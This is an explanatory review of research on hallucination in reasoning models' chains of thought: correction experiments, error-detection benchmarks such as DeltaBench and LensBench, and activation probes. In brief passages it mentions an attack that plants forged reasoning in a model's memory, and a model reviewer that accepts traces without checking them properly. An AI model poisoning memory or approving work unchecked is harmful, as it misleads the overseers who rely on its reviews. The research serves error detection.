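| Average per trace | Control | Lookup | False-premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,029 | 1,409 | 1,173 |
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.73 | 7.01 |
| Repetitions of each key claim | 1.31 | 1.42 | 2.06 |
| Reflections | 4.40 | 9.33 | 7.12 |
| Hedging words ("perhaps", "maybe") | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |

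The key claims are the claims, up to five per trace, that matter most to the answer. Key claims in the control traces must be mostly true, since those traces contain so few false claims. False key claims in the lookup traces recur hardly more often than key claims in the control traces. False key claims in the false-premise traces recur clearly more often, but some of that repetition may be R1 restating the question.

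The lookup traces contain 2.12 times as many reflections as the controls. The paper also reports "220% more" hedging words, but the counts show 2.2 times as many, or 120% more. Some of the difference arises because the lookup traces are longer. Per thousand tokens, they have about 6.6 reflections and 26 hedging words, compared with 4.3 and 16 in the controls, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. The type of question probably matters too, because recalling a document number may lead to more guessing than explaining a protocol.

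Lu and colleagues argue that reflection makes the model more confident in its false claims. They write the change in confidence between an earlier claim p and its later version q as

Δconf = α · f + (1 − α) · g,

where f is the support from the preceding reasoning, g is the pull towards claims that match the user's prompt, and α sets the balance between them. However, they never measured confidence. They judged it by reading the traces, and they list this as a limitation. The extra hedging words show more expressed doubt, if anything. In the RFC 3866 trace, R1 becomes less sure of itself for a while, then invents a web page that agrees with it.

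The false-premise traces show more clearly how a false claim survives. R1 corrected or rejected 74% of the planted facts and adopted an average of 0.76 per trace, but it also adopted 2.94 false claims of its own, about four-fifths of the total. One question is why machines must validate a checksum to prevent forgery of an HMAC, a type of security code. The premise is wrong because a checksum catches accidental damage, while forging an HMAC requires a secret key. R1's trace includes this objection, but it then supposes that the HMAC travels inside the data that the checksum covers and concludes that the RFC probably does require the check.

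### Accepting a correction without recovering the answer

If a false claim leads to a wrong answer, correcting the claim early might fix the answer. Lu and colleagues tested this on 40 hallucinated traces by inserting a correction before, at or after the first false statement in each. They then deleted everything after the correction and had a model continue the trace. The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but only 22.5% of cases ended with the hallucination reversed.

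In one example, the model accepts the correction and drops a false claim that depended on the original error. A different false claim remains, and the answer is still wrong, just as correcting only the 29 would not have fixed the 1024 problem. In another example, the model rejects the correction and makes a new error.

The scoring widens the gap between the two percentages. An edit counted as accepted if the revised trace repeated it word for word or clearly integrated it, which is a lenient standard. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any factual error, so a partly corrected answer still failed. Yu and colleagues warn that the two rates pool different sets of cases and can't be combined, so dividing 22.5 by 71.83 doesn't show that 31% of accepted corrections led to recovery.

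A bigger problem with the experiment is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces, but a much smaller 14-billion-parameter version continued them after the edit. Some of the failures may have happened only because the smaller model didn't know the answer. That would fit the finding that corrections helped less in lookup cases. For example, a model that learns RFC 3866 isn't about email still needs to know which document that RFC replaced.

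### Looking for the same pattern inside the model

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for signs of hallucination in the model's internal activity. The International Conference on Learning Representations published the paper in 2026 as *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a set of probabilities for the next token. A technique called LogitLens converts an earlier layer's output in the same way, which shows roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. The Reasoning Score uses this as follows:

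1. Choose a set J of late layers.
2. For each token t in a reasoning step, convert the output of each layer j in J into probabilities, q_j(t).
3. Measure how far these are from the final layer's probabilities, q_N(t), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. Average over the layers, then over the tokens in the step.

Score of step k = mean over t in step k of [ mean over j in J of JSD(q_N(t), q_j(t)) ]

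Suppose a late layer splits its probability evenly between "1" and "29", and the final layer puts all its probability on "1". The divergence is about 0.31 bits. If both layers put all their probability on "1", the divergence is 0.

A high score means that the prediction was still changing in the model's later layers. Sun and colleagues interpret a high score as deep reasoning and a low score as shallow pattern-matching. They tested this on school maths problems with an irrelevant detail added. Steps that went wrong because of the detail scored lower than other steps. This supports treating a low score as a sign of distraction, but it's a narrow test of whether the score measures depth of reasoning.

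Sun and colleagues then compared hallucinated and truthful traces in mathematics, science and questions that combine several facts. In the hallucinated traces, the score fluctuated more during the early steps, measured as its standard deviation divided by its mean. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier text when it produces a new token. In the later steps of hallucinated traces, the model gave more attention to earlier steps with unusual scores. Sun and colleagues describe this as backtracking to flawed steps, but the attention measure counts a step as suspect if its score is in the lowest quarter or above a threshold, whether or not the step is false.

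There is some evidence that very high scores do mark errors. When the score jumped sharply from one step to the next, the earlier step was often correct and the later one introduced a mistake. Sun and colleagues call this spurious verification, meaning a check that makes correct work wrong. They attribute it to outcome-based reinforcement learning, but their comparisons don't isolate training as the cause.

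A detector built from these patterns had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.80, depending on the subject and model. AUC is the chance that a random hallucinated trace scores higher than a random truthful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Trace length alone gave an AUC of 0.52 to 0.60. The detector needs access to the model's activations, so it can't be used on most commercial models. It also gives one score for the whole trace, without identifying which claim is false.

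### Invented edges and valid deductions

Graph colouring makes it much easier to see what depends on a false claim. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. The task is to colour the points so that no edge has the same colour at both ends.

Suppose that in a puzzle, four people must each wear one of three colours, and friends must wear different colours. All four are friends with each other, except that Ann and Dan have never met. Ann and Dan can wear the same colour, so the puzzle is solvable. If a trace includes the false claim that they are friends, the four people would need four colours, and it follows logically from that claim that the puzzle is impossible.

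*Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) found that reasoning models make errors by inventing details of the problem. The researchers gave six models graph-colouring puzzles with eight points and four colours, and listed every edge in the prompt. Most of the errors were claims that a solvable puzzle was impossible. The researchers searched the models' text for edges that weren't in the prompt, then tested whether the answer would be correct if those edges existed. For DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles in mathematical wording, it would have been correct in 33 of 39 cases. For Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort, it would have been correct in only 17 of 143, so invented edges don't explain all the errors.

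The written reasoning might not reflect how the model reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg ran a second test that used only the answers. Models most often invented the edge between the two highest-numbered points. The researchers built solvable puzzles that lacked this edge and would become impossible if it were added. Error rates rose for almost every model, which is good evidence that the invented edges cause wrong answers.

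An invented edge is what Yu and colleagues call an unsupported premise, so a reviewer who doesn't compare the edges with the prompt could approve every later step.

Many responses contained an invented edge but did not wrongly answer "impossible", sometimes because the model corrected the error. Heyman and Zylberberg saw a considerable number of these corrections but had no systematic way to find them.

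### Errors that researchers insert

So far, false claims look hard to shake off. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found nearly the opposite. They took correct traces from nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and cut each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. At the cut they made one of seven changes:

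- a correct step by another model, or a paraphrase of the trace so far
- random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact, or the start of a trace on another topic

The model that wrote the trace then continued it eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. The problems covered mathematics, science and logic, and every model had already solved them all.

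Most models recovered almost every time. In one trace, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. The strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, separated by some of the models' own reasoning.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well, and early changes did more harm than late ones. Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, even though it added no error. About 15% of sentences in a trace normally expressed doubt about what came before, but only about 8% did after a paraphrase, and most models wrote much shorter traces. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. Their results from adding the word "Wait" support this in some cases. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" raised robustness by about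 20 percentage points after an early switch to another topic, but by only 1 point after an early false fact.

Recovery also makes traces longer. Inserting a false fact lengthened them by 10% to 22% for seven of the nine models, and by much more for the other two. A trace may therefore be long because the model caught an error.

*PHRBench* (2026) tests how models reason after a hallucination. Hallucinated context reduced final accuracy by 7.7% on average and by 16.9% for GPT-5.2, with larger drops for stronger models. In the other study, by contrast, larger models were generally more robust. One possible reason is that its problems had to be easy enough for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the larger ones had little trouble recovering.

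### Why a model's own errors may be different

Lu and colleagues used RFC lookups that R1 got wrong at least four times out of five, while von Recum and colleagues interrupted the models on problems that every model could solve. Both results make sense if a model tends to end up at the answer it would have given without the inserted text. It would then recover from an inserted error when it knows how to solve the problem, and return to its wrong answer despite an inserted correction when it lacks the fact.

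An experiment in which models swapped traces supports this. Robustness depended far more on which model continued the trace than on the text it was given. QwQ-32B, a strong model, was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued traces begun by the smallest model. The smallest model was robust on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, about the same as when it continued its own (65.3%).

Inserted errors may also be easier for a model to notice than its own. A different model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the false facts and wrong steps, so they may not read like the rest of the trace. One model responded even to a correct inserted step with "Wait" before accepting it. A model writes its own mistakes in its usual style, and they may follow from a misunderstanding it still has.

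A fairer test would take false statements that a model wrote itself, on problems it usually solves, and have the model continue from each one many times. Direct evidence about reuse is still scarce. The only example Yu and colleagues give is an attack that plants forged reasoning in a model's stored memory, which doesn't show how often models reuse ordinary errors.

### How many errors are in the RFC 3866 trace?

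The answer depends on how the statements are related.

| Statement in the trace | Is it a separate error? |
|---|---|
| RFC 3866 concerns Message-ID fields in email | Yes, this is where the error starts |
| Its title is about Message-ID fields | Arguably not, since it restates the error with more detail |
| Perhaps it replaced RFC 822 | No, the model asks and moves on |
| A web page confirms the title | Yes, this is invented evidence |
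| It replaced no earlier RFC | No, this follows from the earlier errors |

Counting every false assertion gives four errors, while counting only new ones gives two. If the model had repeated the title ten more times, the first count would be fourteen and the second would still be two. If it had retracted all the false claims, a count of only the errors that affect the answer would be zero.

Whether to count withdrawn claims also changes the averages. The lookup traces contain an average of 6.73 false claims each, but R1 later corrected or rejected more than half of them, which leaves about three. Those three may also depend on one another. Lu and colleagues traced the links between claims only in their examples and counted each claim separately in their totals. Some detectors now keep a running estimate of whether the trace so far is sound, which at least allows for withdrawn claims.

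Counting separate errors therefore requires a map of which steps depend on which, and that map is hard to make. Yu and colleagues point out that a trace may leave out a premise it relies on, or support the same claim in several ways. Their annotators agreed well on whether a step reused an earlier error, but the researchers caution that this agreement doesn't validate the map itself.

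## DeltaBench: asking models to find the errors

Few projects have the resources to have people map every trace by hand. Many ask another model to look for the errors instead, as Rahmanian and colleagues did for their second set of class diagrams. To test how well this works, researchers need many traces in which people have already marked the errors. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a collection, called DeltaBench.

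The best model tested on DeltaBench found a little over half of the faulty sections, and most of the sections it flagged were ones the human annotators considered sound. Newer models do much better on other test sets, but long traces are still a problem for them.

### How people cut and labelled the traces

DeltaBench contains 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces cover mathematics (562), programming (373), science and general reasoning. The average trace has 4,418 tokens and the longest has 13,246.

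To build DeltaBench, He et al. first split each trace at its blank lines. This produced too many small pieces for people to label, so they used GPT-4 to group neighbouring pieces into sections, each covering one sub-task such as analysing the problem or checking a result. Traces have 2 to 53 sections, with an average of 16. Large sections make the reviewer's job easier in one respect, because a reviewer that objects to the wrong sentence still gets credit if the section contains an error elsewhere.

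The annotators had master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant subjects. For each section, they recorded whether it:

- tried a new strategy
- helped to reach the right answer
- contained an error and, if so, where the error began and how to correct it
- reflected on earlier work, and whether that reflection was correct

Three people annotated each trace and two more reviewed it, which cost about $15 per trace. Some of the work overlapped to allow consistency checks, but the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed.

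DeltaBench uses traces that automatic checks flagged as probably containing errors, mainly because the final answer was wrong. The three models answered about 65% of the candidate questions correctly, so the selected traces are not a random sample and can't show how often reasoning goes wrong in general. DeltaBench also has few traces in which two errors cancel out and the answer is right.

### What the labels show about the traces

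On average, the annotators judged 27% of the reasoning useless. They also judged 67.8% of the reflections useless, meaning that they didn't lead to the right answer. Both figures would probably be lower in a random sample, since a section is less likely to be judged useful when its trace never reaches the right answer.

The paper gives each type's share of the errors, but not the share of sections that contain an error. In mathematics, the most common types were faulty reasoning (25.3% of errors), misunderstanding (15.7%) and calculation (15.4%). In physics, chemistry and biology, misunderstanding was the most common (20.4%), and wrong knowledge and faulty reasoning each made up 17.3%.

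"Hallucination" is one of 23 error sub-types, grouped with redundancy and other special cases. Factual errors and invalid premises have their own sub-types, so counting only the errors labelled "hallucination" would miss much of what Yu and colleagues mean by the word.

### Scoring the reviewers

He and colleagues tested LLM judges and process reward models. Each LLM judge read the whole trace and had to list all the faulty sections. Developers use process reward models mainly to train other models or to choose between several attempts at a problem. These models give each section a score, so the researchers counted a section as flagged if its score was more than one standard deviation below the model's mean score on DeltaBench. With a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, any section scoring below 0.5 would be flagged.

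DeltaBench calculates F1 for each trace and averages the results, so a trace with one faulty section counts as much as a trace with ten.

| Reviewer | Type | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | judge | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | judge | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | judge | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | reward model | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
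| DeepSeek-R1 | judge | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | judge | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | reward model | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.4% |

Reasoning models were no better at finding errors in the traces than ordinary chat models. DeepSeek-R1 often failed to follow the review instructions, and o1-preview tended to accept traces without checking them properly. R1 also scored 36% lower on its own traces than on other models' traces, which fits the idea that a model has trouble detecting mistakes in its own style. Most models were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors.

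The low scores of the reward models depend partly on the cut-off. Setting it at a fixed quantile of the scores raises the F1 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 29.2% to 46.5%, above GPT-4-turbo's. He et al. reject this result as inflated because a quantile forces the model to flag a fixed proportion of sections. But their own cut-off also comes from the scores on DeltaBench, so it isn't clear that judges are better than reward models. A reward model can also be useful without a cut-off, by showing a human reader where to look first. The section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest was faulty in 49% of traces.

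The judges did noticeably worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. The reward models' performance varied less with length, which He and colleagues attribute to the models scoring one section at a time. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) later supported this explanation by showing that GPT-4o-mini did better on DeltaBench when it checked the trace claim by claim than when it judged the whole trace at once. The much smaller Qwen3-4B tended to accept each new claim, so checking claim by claim still requires a capable model.

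### The same reviewer on 5 sections and on 50

F1 can also fall as traces get longer, even if the reviewer judges each section just as well. Suppose every trace has exactly one faulty section, and a reviewer independently flags 80% of faulty sections and 5% of sound ones.

| | 5 sections | 50 sections |
|---|---|---|
| Sound sections | 4 | 49 |
| Expected false alarms | 0.2 | 2.45 |
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 19% | 92% |
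| Precision over many such traces | 80% | 25% |
| F1 over many such traces | 80% | 38% |

To get as few false alarms on the long trace as on the short one, the reviewer would have to flag only about 0.4% of correct sections instead of 5%.

If longer traces contain more errors, say 10 faulty sections out of 50, precision and F1 both return to 80%. So the drop on DeltaBench's longer traces could come from weaker reviewing, a smaller share of faulty sections, or both. The paper doesn't report the share of faulty sections at each length, so we can't separate the two. Even with an F1 of 80%, the reviewer would find all ten faulty sections only 11% of the time.

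False alarms matter even more when developers use a reviewer to filter training data. If they used this reviewer and discarded every trace with a flagged section, they would lose 23% of error-free traces with 5 sections and 92% of those with 50. The remaining data would consist mostly of short traces, even if the long ones were just as good.

Some tools are designed to miss fewer errors, even if they raise more false alarms. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, describe a program that checks the factual claims in a trace against web sources. It flags a claim as an error if the sources conflict or it finds none, and leaves the user to decide. Yu and colleagues would label the claims without sources "unknown". The user could have many flagged claims to sort through in a trace with a hundred sentences.

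### What newer reviewers achieve

The DeltaBench scores are for models from early 2025. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of 200 model-written solutions to advanced math competition problems. People spent more than 500 hours labeling these solutions.

The main score, balanced F1, combines the share of faulty steps the reviewer flags with the share of sound steps it leaves alone. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5%. The strongest process reward models in the original *Hard2Verify* tests scored between 35% and 60%.

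These numbers aren't comparable to DeltaBench's 40.8%, because the metric and the material are both different. A *Hard2Verify* solution has about nine steps, about four of them faulty, so a reviewer has few sound steps to flag by mistake. Opus 4.6 found 62.5% of the faulty steps, which, together with its balanced F1, implies that it flagged about 10% of the sound ones. At the same rates, it would raise about five false alarms on a 50-step trace with one error, and only about one in nine of its flags would be correct.

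A group of reviewers can do better than one. In the *Reasoning Jury* experiments, three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b listed the errors separately. The copies then debated their lists, or another model call merged the lists. This method beat Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Opus.

The scores depend only on whether a reviewer flags the right step, so a reviewer who gives the wrong explanation still gets full credit. Some evidence suggests that the explanations are useful. A jury found faults in 877 of a model's 1,920 attempts at competition problems, and the model then retried those attempts. It got 76.2% of the retries right when given the jury's explanations and severity ratings, and 71.2% when given only the locations of the faults.

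A model's score at finding errors can depend as much on the test material as on the model. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) also reports results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which had an F1 of 26.4% on DeltaBench. The model's F1 for detecting that a solution contains an error was about 90% on ProcessBench, an older set of mathematics solutions, and about 71% on the newer OPV-Bench. The solutions in ProcessBench come from models without long reasoning, which tend to make more elementary mistakes.

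Finding the exact error is harder than noticing that there is one. Without access to the standard answers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 was 72% accurate on OPV-Bench at judging whether a solution contained an error. Its accuracy was 57% when it also had to name the first wrong step.

Wu and colleagues deal with long traces by summarizing them before review. One model condenses the trace to the steps that lead to the answer, dropping dead ends and repeated calculations. A second model, trained on expert labels, checks the summary. This reviewer scored an F1 of 83.1% at detecting errors on OPV-Bench, compared with 76.3% for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. The method suits people who care mainly about the answer, but it can't find a false claim in a branch that the summary leaves out. The summary may also correct an error in the trace or introduce a new one.

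### Where an error shows and where it began

In a long trace, reviewers often notice an error only after later steps have used it. Many reviewers check whether each step follows from the steps before it. If such a reviewer accepts the wrong remainder of 29 in the 1024 trace, it later flags a result that no longer fits instead of the remainder that caused the problem.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on arithmetic puzzles with controlled reasoning depth. A step-by-step reviewer built on Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.4% on puzzles of depth 2 but only 46.6% on puzzles of depth 8. Deeper puzzles presumably also have more steps, so false alarms alone would cause some of this fall.

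Their own method, PRO, also checks whether each step can support the next one. If a step seems to follow from the earlier text but can't support what comes next, PRO cuts that part of the trace into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five steps where the error may have begun, rewrites each of them, and checks whether the rewrite removes the problem.

PRO scored 56.5% at depth 8, which is better but still far below its 98.4% at depth 2. In the medical tests, it was more accurate than the step-by-step reviewer on faulty traces but less accurate on sound ones, with all four models tested. With Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy rose from 27.6% to 40.0% on faulty traces but fell from 81.8% to 71.1% on sound ones, so part of the improvement came with more false alarms.

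*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in records of AI agents at work. On the longest quarter of the records, reviewers' accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points, and their accuracy at identifying the first error fell by 11 to 22 points. A larger drop is expected for the first error, because one false alarm earlier in the record makes the answer wrong.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that smaller models tend to point to a step after the first error in their own reasoning, though less so when the reasoning consists of clearly separated thoughts. However, three models, rather than humans, marked the true first error in this study. When they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest step any of them named, which makes later answers look late even if they are right.

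Position is also distinct from length and depth. A direct test of its effect would be to put the same error near the beginning, middle and end of one trace and compare how often reviewers find it.

### ReasoningLens and its planted errors

Researchers who study natural errors depend on people to find them all, and some types are rare. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningLens*, planted errors instead. They took long traces from a public collection and had GPT-5.4 remove any that already contained errors, because a reviewer that found one of those would be marked down for a false alarm. GPT-5.4 then chose places for new errors and rewrote the text there to fit its surroundings. People checked the results and discarded any that were incoherent or ambiguous, which left the 130 traces that make up LensBench.

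ReasoningLens is a tool for reading traces. It cuts a trace at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which often signal a change of direction. A model then groups the pieces into blocks, such as a reasoning step, an intermediate answer or a check, and the tool draws the blocks as a tree. The lines between blocks show where the reasoning moves forward, checks an earlier result or goes back to try something else. A reader can open a block to see its recalled facts, calculations and conclusions.

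The tool also includes an automatic reviewer, which reads the trace in order, keeps a compressed record of what it has read, and can use external tools to check doubtful claims. Its overall F1 on LensBench ranged from 66.3% with Qwen3-32B to 82.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The published recall figures fit a total of 438 planted errors, divided as follows.

| Type | Planted | Found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | F1 |
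|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking (needless repetition) | 213 | 188 | 87.0% |
| Formal (arithmetic, syntax, notation) | 86 | 74 | 86.0% |
| Logical | 85 | 41 | 60.3% |
| Safety (harmful or private content) | 33 | 32 | 98.5% |
| Knowledge | 21 | 14 | 65.1% |

More than half of these are overthinking or safety problems, which needn't involve a false claim. Without them, F1 falls from 82.3% to about 73%. It is about 61% for logical and knowledge errors alone, and the reviewer missed more than half of the logical errors. The 82.3% figure therefore overstates how well the tool finds hallucinations.

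Zhang and colleagues planted errors partly because natural errors are unevenly distributed. But LensBench is uneven too, with ten times as many cases of overthinking as knowledge errors.

### Are planted errors like natural ones?

The main advantage of planting errors is that researchers know exactly where each one is. DeltaBench relies on annotators to find the errors, and they may have missed some. If a model flags one of these, it counts as a false alarm, so GPT-4-turbo's true precision may be higher than 37%.

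However, a planted error may not affect the rest of the trace the way a natural one would. An example from LensBench asks for the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle, which is 1/4. One planted error evaluates an integral as 1/4 instead of 1/8, which leads to a probability of 1/2. Another misstates a formula and leads to 5/8. The trace still ends with the correct answer. The published example leaves out the three sections before the conclusion, so it isn't clear how the trace gets from 5/8 back to 1/4.

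If a model had made these errors itself, it might have carried them through to the end, or noticed them and explained the correction. Here the errors were planted in a sound trace, so the conclusion contradicts the planted values. A reviewer could find the error by looking for contradictions, without knowing the formula, but a reviewer that accepts any trace with a correct answer would miss it. Planted errors could therefore be easier or harder to find than natural ones, depending on how the reviewer works.

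*MedPRMBench* (2026), a collection of medical reasoning with planted errors, tests a related concern, that errors might be easier to spot in reasoning originally written by a model than by experts. Four of six LLM judges and a reward model trained for the benchmark were worse at detecting errors in the model-written reasoning. The other two judges, which flagged many steps, were about four points better on it. All the errors in this comparison were planted, so it can't show whether natural ones are harder to detect.

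The filter causes another problem because GPT-5.4 will miss some of the original errors. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate traces contain errors and the filter catches 80% of them without rejecting any sound traces. That leaves 60 faulty traces among 760, or about 8%. In a set of 130, about ten would contain an unlabelled error that GPT-5.4 missed. The people who checked LensBench might have noticed some of these, but the published instructions were to judge the planted errors and the labels, not to search for others.

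The filter probably also makes the set easier, because traces in which GPT-5.4 finds no errors are likely to come from easier questions and have fewer false starts. GPT-5.4 wrote the new errors by changing selected passages, so most of them fit within a passage. A poor choice of strategy that gradually misdirects the whole trace is much harder to insert. Reviewers found strategy errors the hardest type on DeltaBench, so LensBench may leave out some of the most difficult cases.

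## Detectors trained on thousands of traces, and a test of what they read

An LLM judge has to read a whole trace and write out its objections, which is slow and expensive. A trained detector only computes a score, so it can check every sentence while the model is still writing. But training one takes thousands of labelled traces, and the labels determine what the detector learns to find. Several recent detectors use labels that depend on whether the final answer was right. Such a detector can score well in evaluations and still miss false reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

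### One score for the sentence, another for the trace so far

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs alongside the model. Its first author, Haolang Lu, also led the audit of RFC questions. The detector treats each sentence as a step and produces two scores. The step score estimates whether the current sentence introduces something false or unsupported. The prefix score estimates whether the trace up to that point has gone wrong. If an earlier step wrongly gave the remainder as 29 and the current step correctly multiplies 29 by 24, the step score should be low and the prefix score high.

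Both scores come from probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing each token). For each sentence, the detector:

1. takes the activations of every token in the sentence from one of the model's middle layers
2. averages them, with the last token counting about 2.7 times as much as the first, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence
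3. feeds the average to the first probe, which gives the step score
4. feeds the average and the step score to the second probe, which gives the prefix score

Averaging over the whole trace would be simpler, but it would obscure new errors. A 20-token sentence that follows 980 tokens of reasoning makes up only 2% of the average.

The second probe's training includes a penalty for ignoring an alarm. If s is the step score and p is the prefix score, the penalty is

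max(0, s − p)² × s².

With s = 0.9 and p = 0.3, the penalty is about 0.29. With s = 0.3 and p = 0.1, it is below 0.004, so weak alarms have little effect. There is no penalty when p is higher than s, so one true sentence doesn't force the prefix score back down. The training also gives extra weight to the last sentence, where the prefix score serves as a verdict on the whole trace.

### Where the labels came from

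Three small models answered questions from existing collections of multi-step factual questions and reasoning puzzles: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the data. Lu and colleagues report more than 10,000 traces, but their data table lists 9,900 questions and about 8,200 usable traces, which contain roughly 202,000 sentences. They report over 40,000 hallucinated sentences, but the rates in the table imply about 54,000. They call the traces long, though the traces average only 18 to 32 sentences.

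Claude first compared the model's final answer with the answer key. It then labelled each sentence and each prefix, knowing whether the answer was right. If the answer was wrong, Claude had to find the point where the reasoning went wrong. The researchers discarded any trace whose last prefix label disagreed with the answer key. They also removed some traces with implausible jumps between labels, such as a sudden recovery at a sentence marked false.

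Human experts checked a 5% sample of what remained and agreed with Claude more than 96% of the time. Since the filter had removed the most obvious contradictions, that figure doesn't measure how well Claude labels traces in general.

The filter also makes the last prefix label depend only on the final answer. The label must be "sound" if the answer is right and "hallucinated" if it is wrong, whatever the reasoning looks like. The step score doesn't have this restriction, because individual sentences in a right-answer trace can still be labeled as hallucinations.

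### How well the two scores work

AUC appears here as a percentage, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| | Llama | Qwen | R1-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled hallucinated | 38.8% | 36.0% | 13.7% |
| Step score, AUC | 87.8% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Step score, F1 | 72.4% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| Traces with a wrong answer | 73.5% | 66.6% | 48.3% |
| Final prefix score, AUC | 72.7% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
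| Final prefix score, accuracy | 78.0% | 76.1% | 87.5% |

The step scores are better than those of earlier probes. SAPLMA, a well-known probe that averages activations, reached an AUC of 82.8% on Llama's sentences. The paper's claim of "over 87% accuracy" at both levels is overstated. Most of the AUC figures are above 87%, but accuracy on the first two models is between 76% and 81%.

Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. If the test traces have the same mix as the full set, a detector that called every Llama trace hallucinated would be right 73.5% of the time, 4.5 points below the trained detector. On the R1-trained model, the trained detector beats such a baseline by about 36 points, but a plain average of all the activations so far did nearly as well, with an AUC of 91.3%.

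Lu and colleagues also split Llama's traces into thirds. The AUC of the step score fell from about 89% in the first third to 82% in the last, so new errors became harder to tell apart from sound sentences as the trace grew. F1 rose from below 35% to nearly 78%. Errors are rarer early on, and with a fixed cut-off the probes found only about a third of them, compared with over 80% near the end. The probes therefore miss a larger share of errors early in the trace, when a monitor is most useful because the model has not yet built on the mistake.

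### Descartes' birthplace and a golf tournament

Two published traces show what the prefix score tracks. In the first, the model is asked when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. It identifies Descartes, then digresses about his birthplace, confusing a French town with a place in the Netherlands and inventing a town called "Herveyn". After seven such sentences, it returns to the question and gives the right dates.

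The prefix score rises from 0.22 to 0.88 during the detour. Claude's prefix label returns to "sound" as soon as the model gets back to dates, but the score is still 0.71 when the reasoning ends eight sentences later. Lu and colleagues present this as the detector registering the recovery, but at their cut-off of 0.5 it would have rejected a correct answer.

It also isn't clear that the label is right. The model stops mentioning the invented town but never corrects the error. The trace is sound again only in the sense that the error didn't affect the answer, and someone reading it to learn about Descartes would still be misinformed.

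The second trace is about five golfers. Ana finished below Mya, Dan finished above Amy, Mya finished second-to-last, and Eve finished below Amy. The model has to say who finished second-to-last. It contradicts itself for more than twenty sentences, placing Ana third, fourth and fifth at different times, and then chooses Mya. The published analysis calls this a catastrophic collapse and gives Dan as the correct answer.

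But the question says Mya finished second-to-last. The only order that fits is Dan, Amy, Eve, Mya, Ana, so the model's answer is right and the answer key is wrong, at least as the paper prints them. Claude had been told the answer was wrong, and it labelled the trace as hallucinated through to the end. If the key had been correct, the same muddled trace would have stayed in the data only if its final label was "sound".

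The golf trace also contains an earlier false sentence, which says that Ana can't finish below Mya if Mya is second-to-last. She can, by finishing last. Claude labelled the sentence sound, although the paper describes it as the source of the trouble. The prefix score jumped there from 0.24 to 0.52, which Lu and colleagues see as an early warning. They may be right, but two examples can't show how often such jumps come before errors.

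### Looking for a jump in the hidden states

A prefix score shows roughly when a trace goes wrong, but it isn't designed to name the first bad step. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, try to find that step from movement. They average the activations in each step, which turns the trace into a series of points. Their idea is that correct reasoning moves from point to point in a regular way, and that the first error shows up as a jump. (The Reasoning Score also reads activations, but it compares layers within a step instead of one step with the next.)

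They built two versions. The "teacher" uses labels that mark which of a trace's steps are correct. It centres the trace on those steps, picks out the directions in which first errors differ most from correct steps, and measures position, speed, acceleration and changes of direction. It can't be used on a new trace, which has no such labels. The "student" learns to imitate the teacher from the activations alone.

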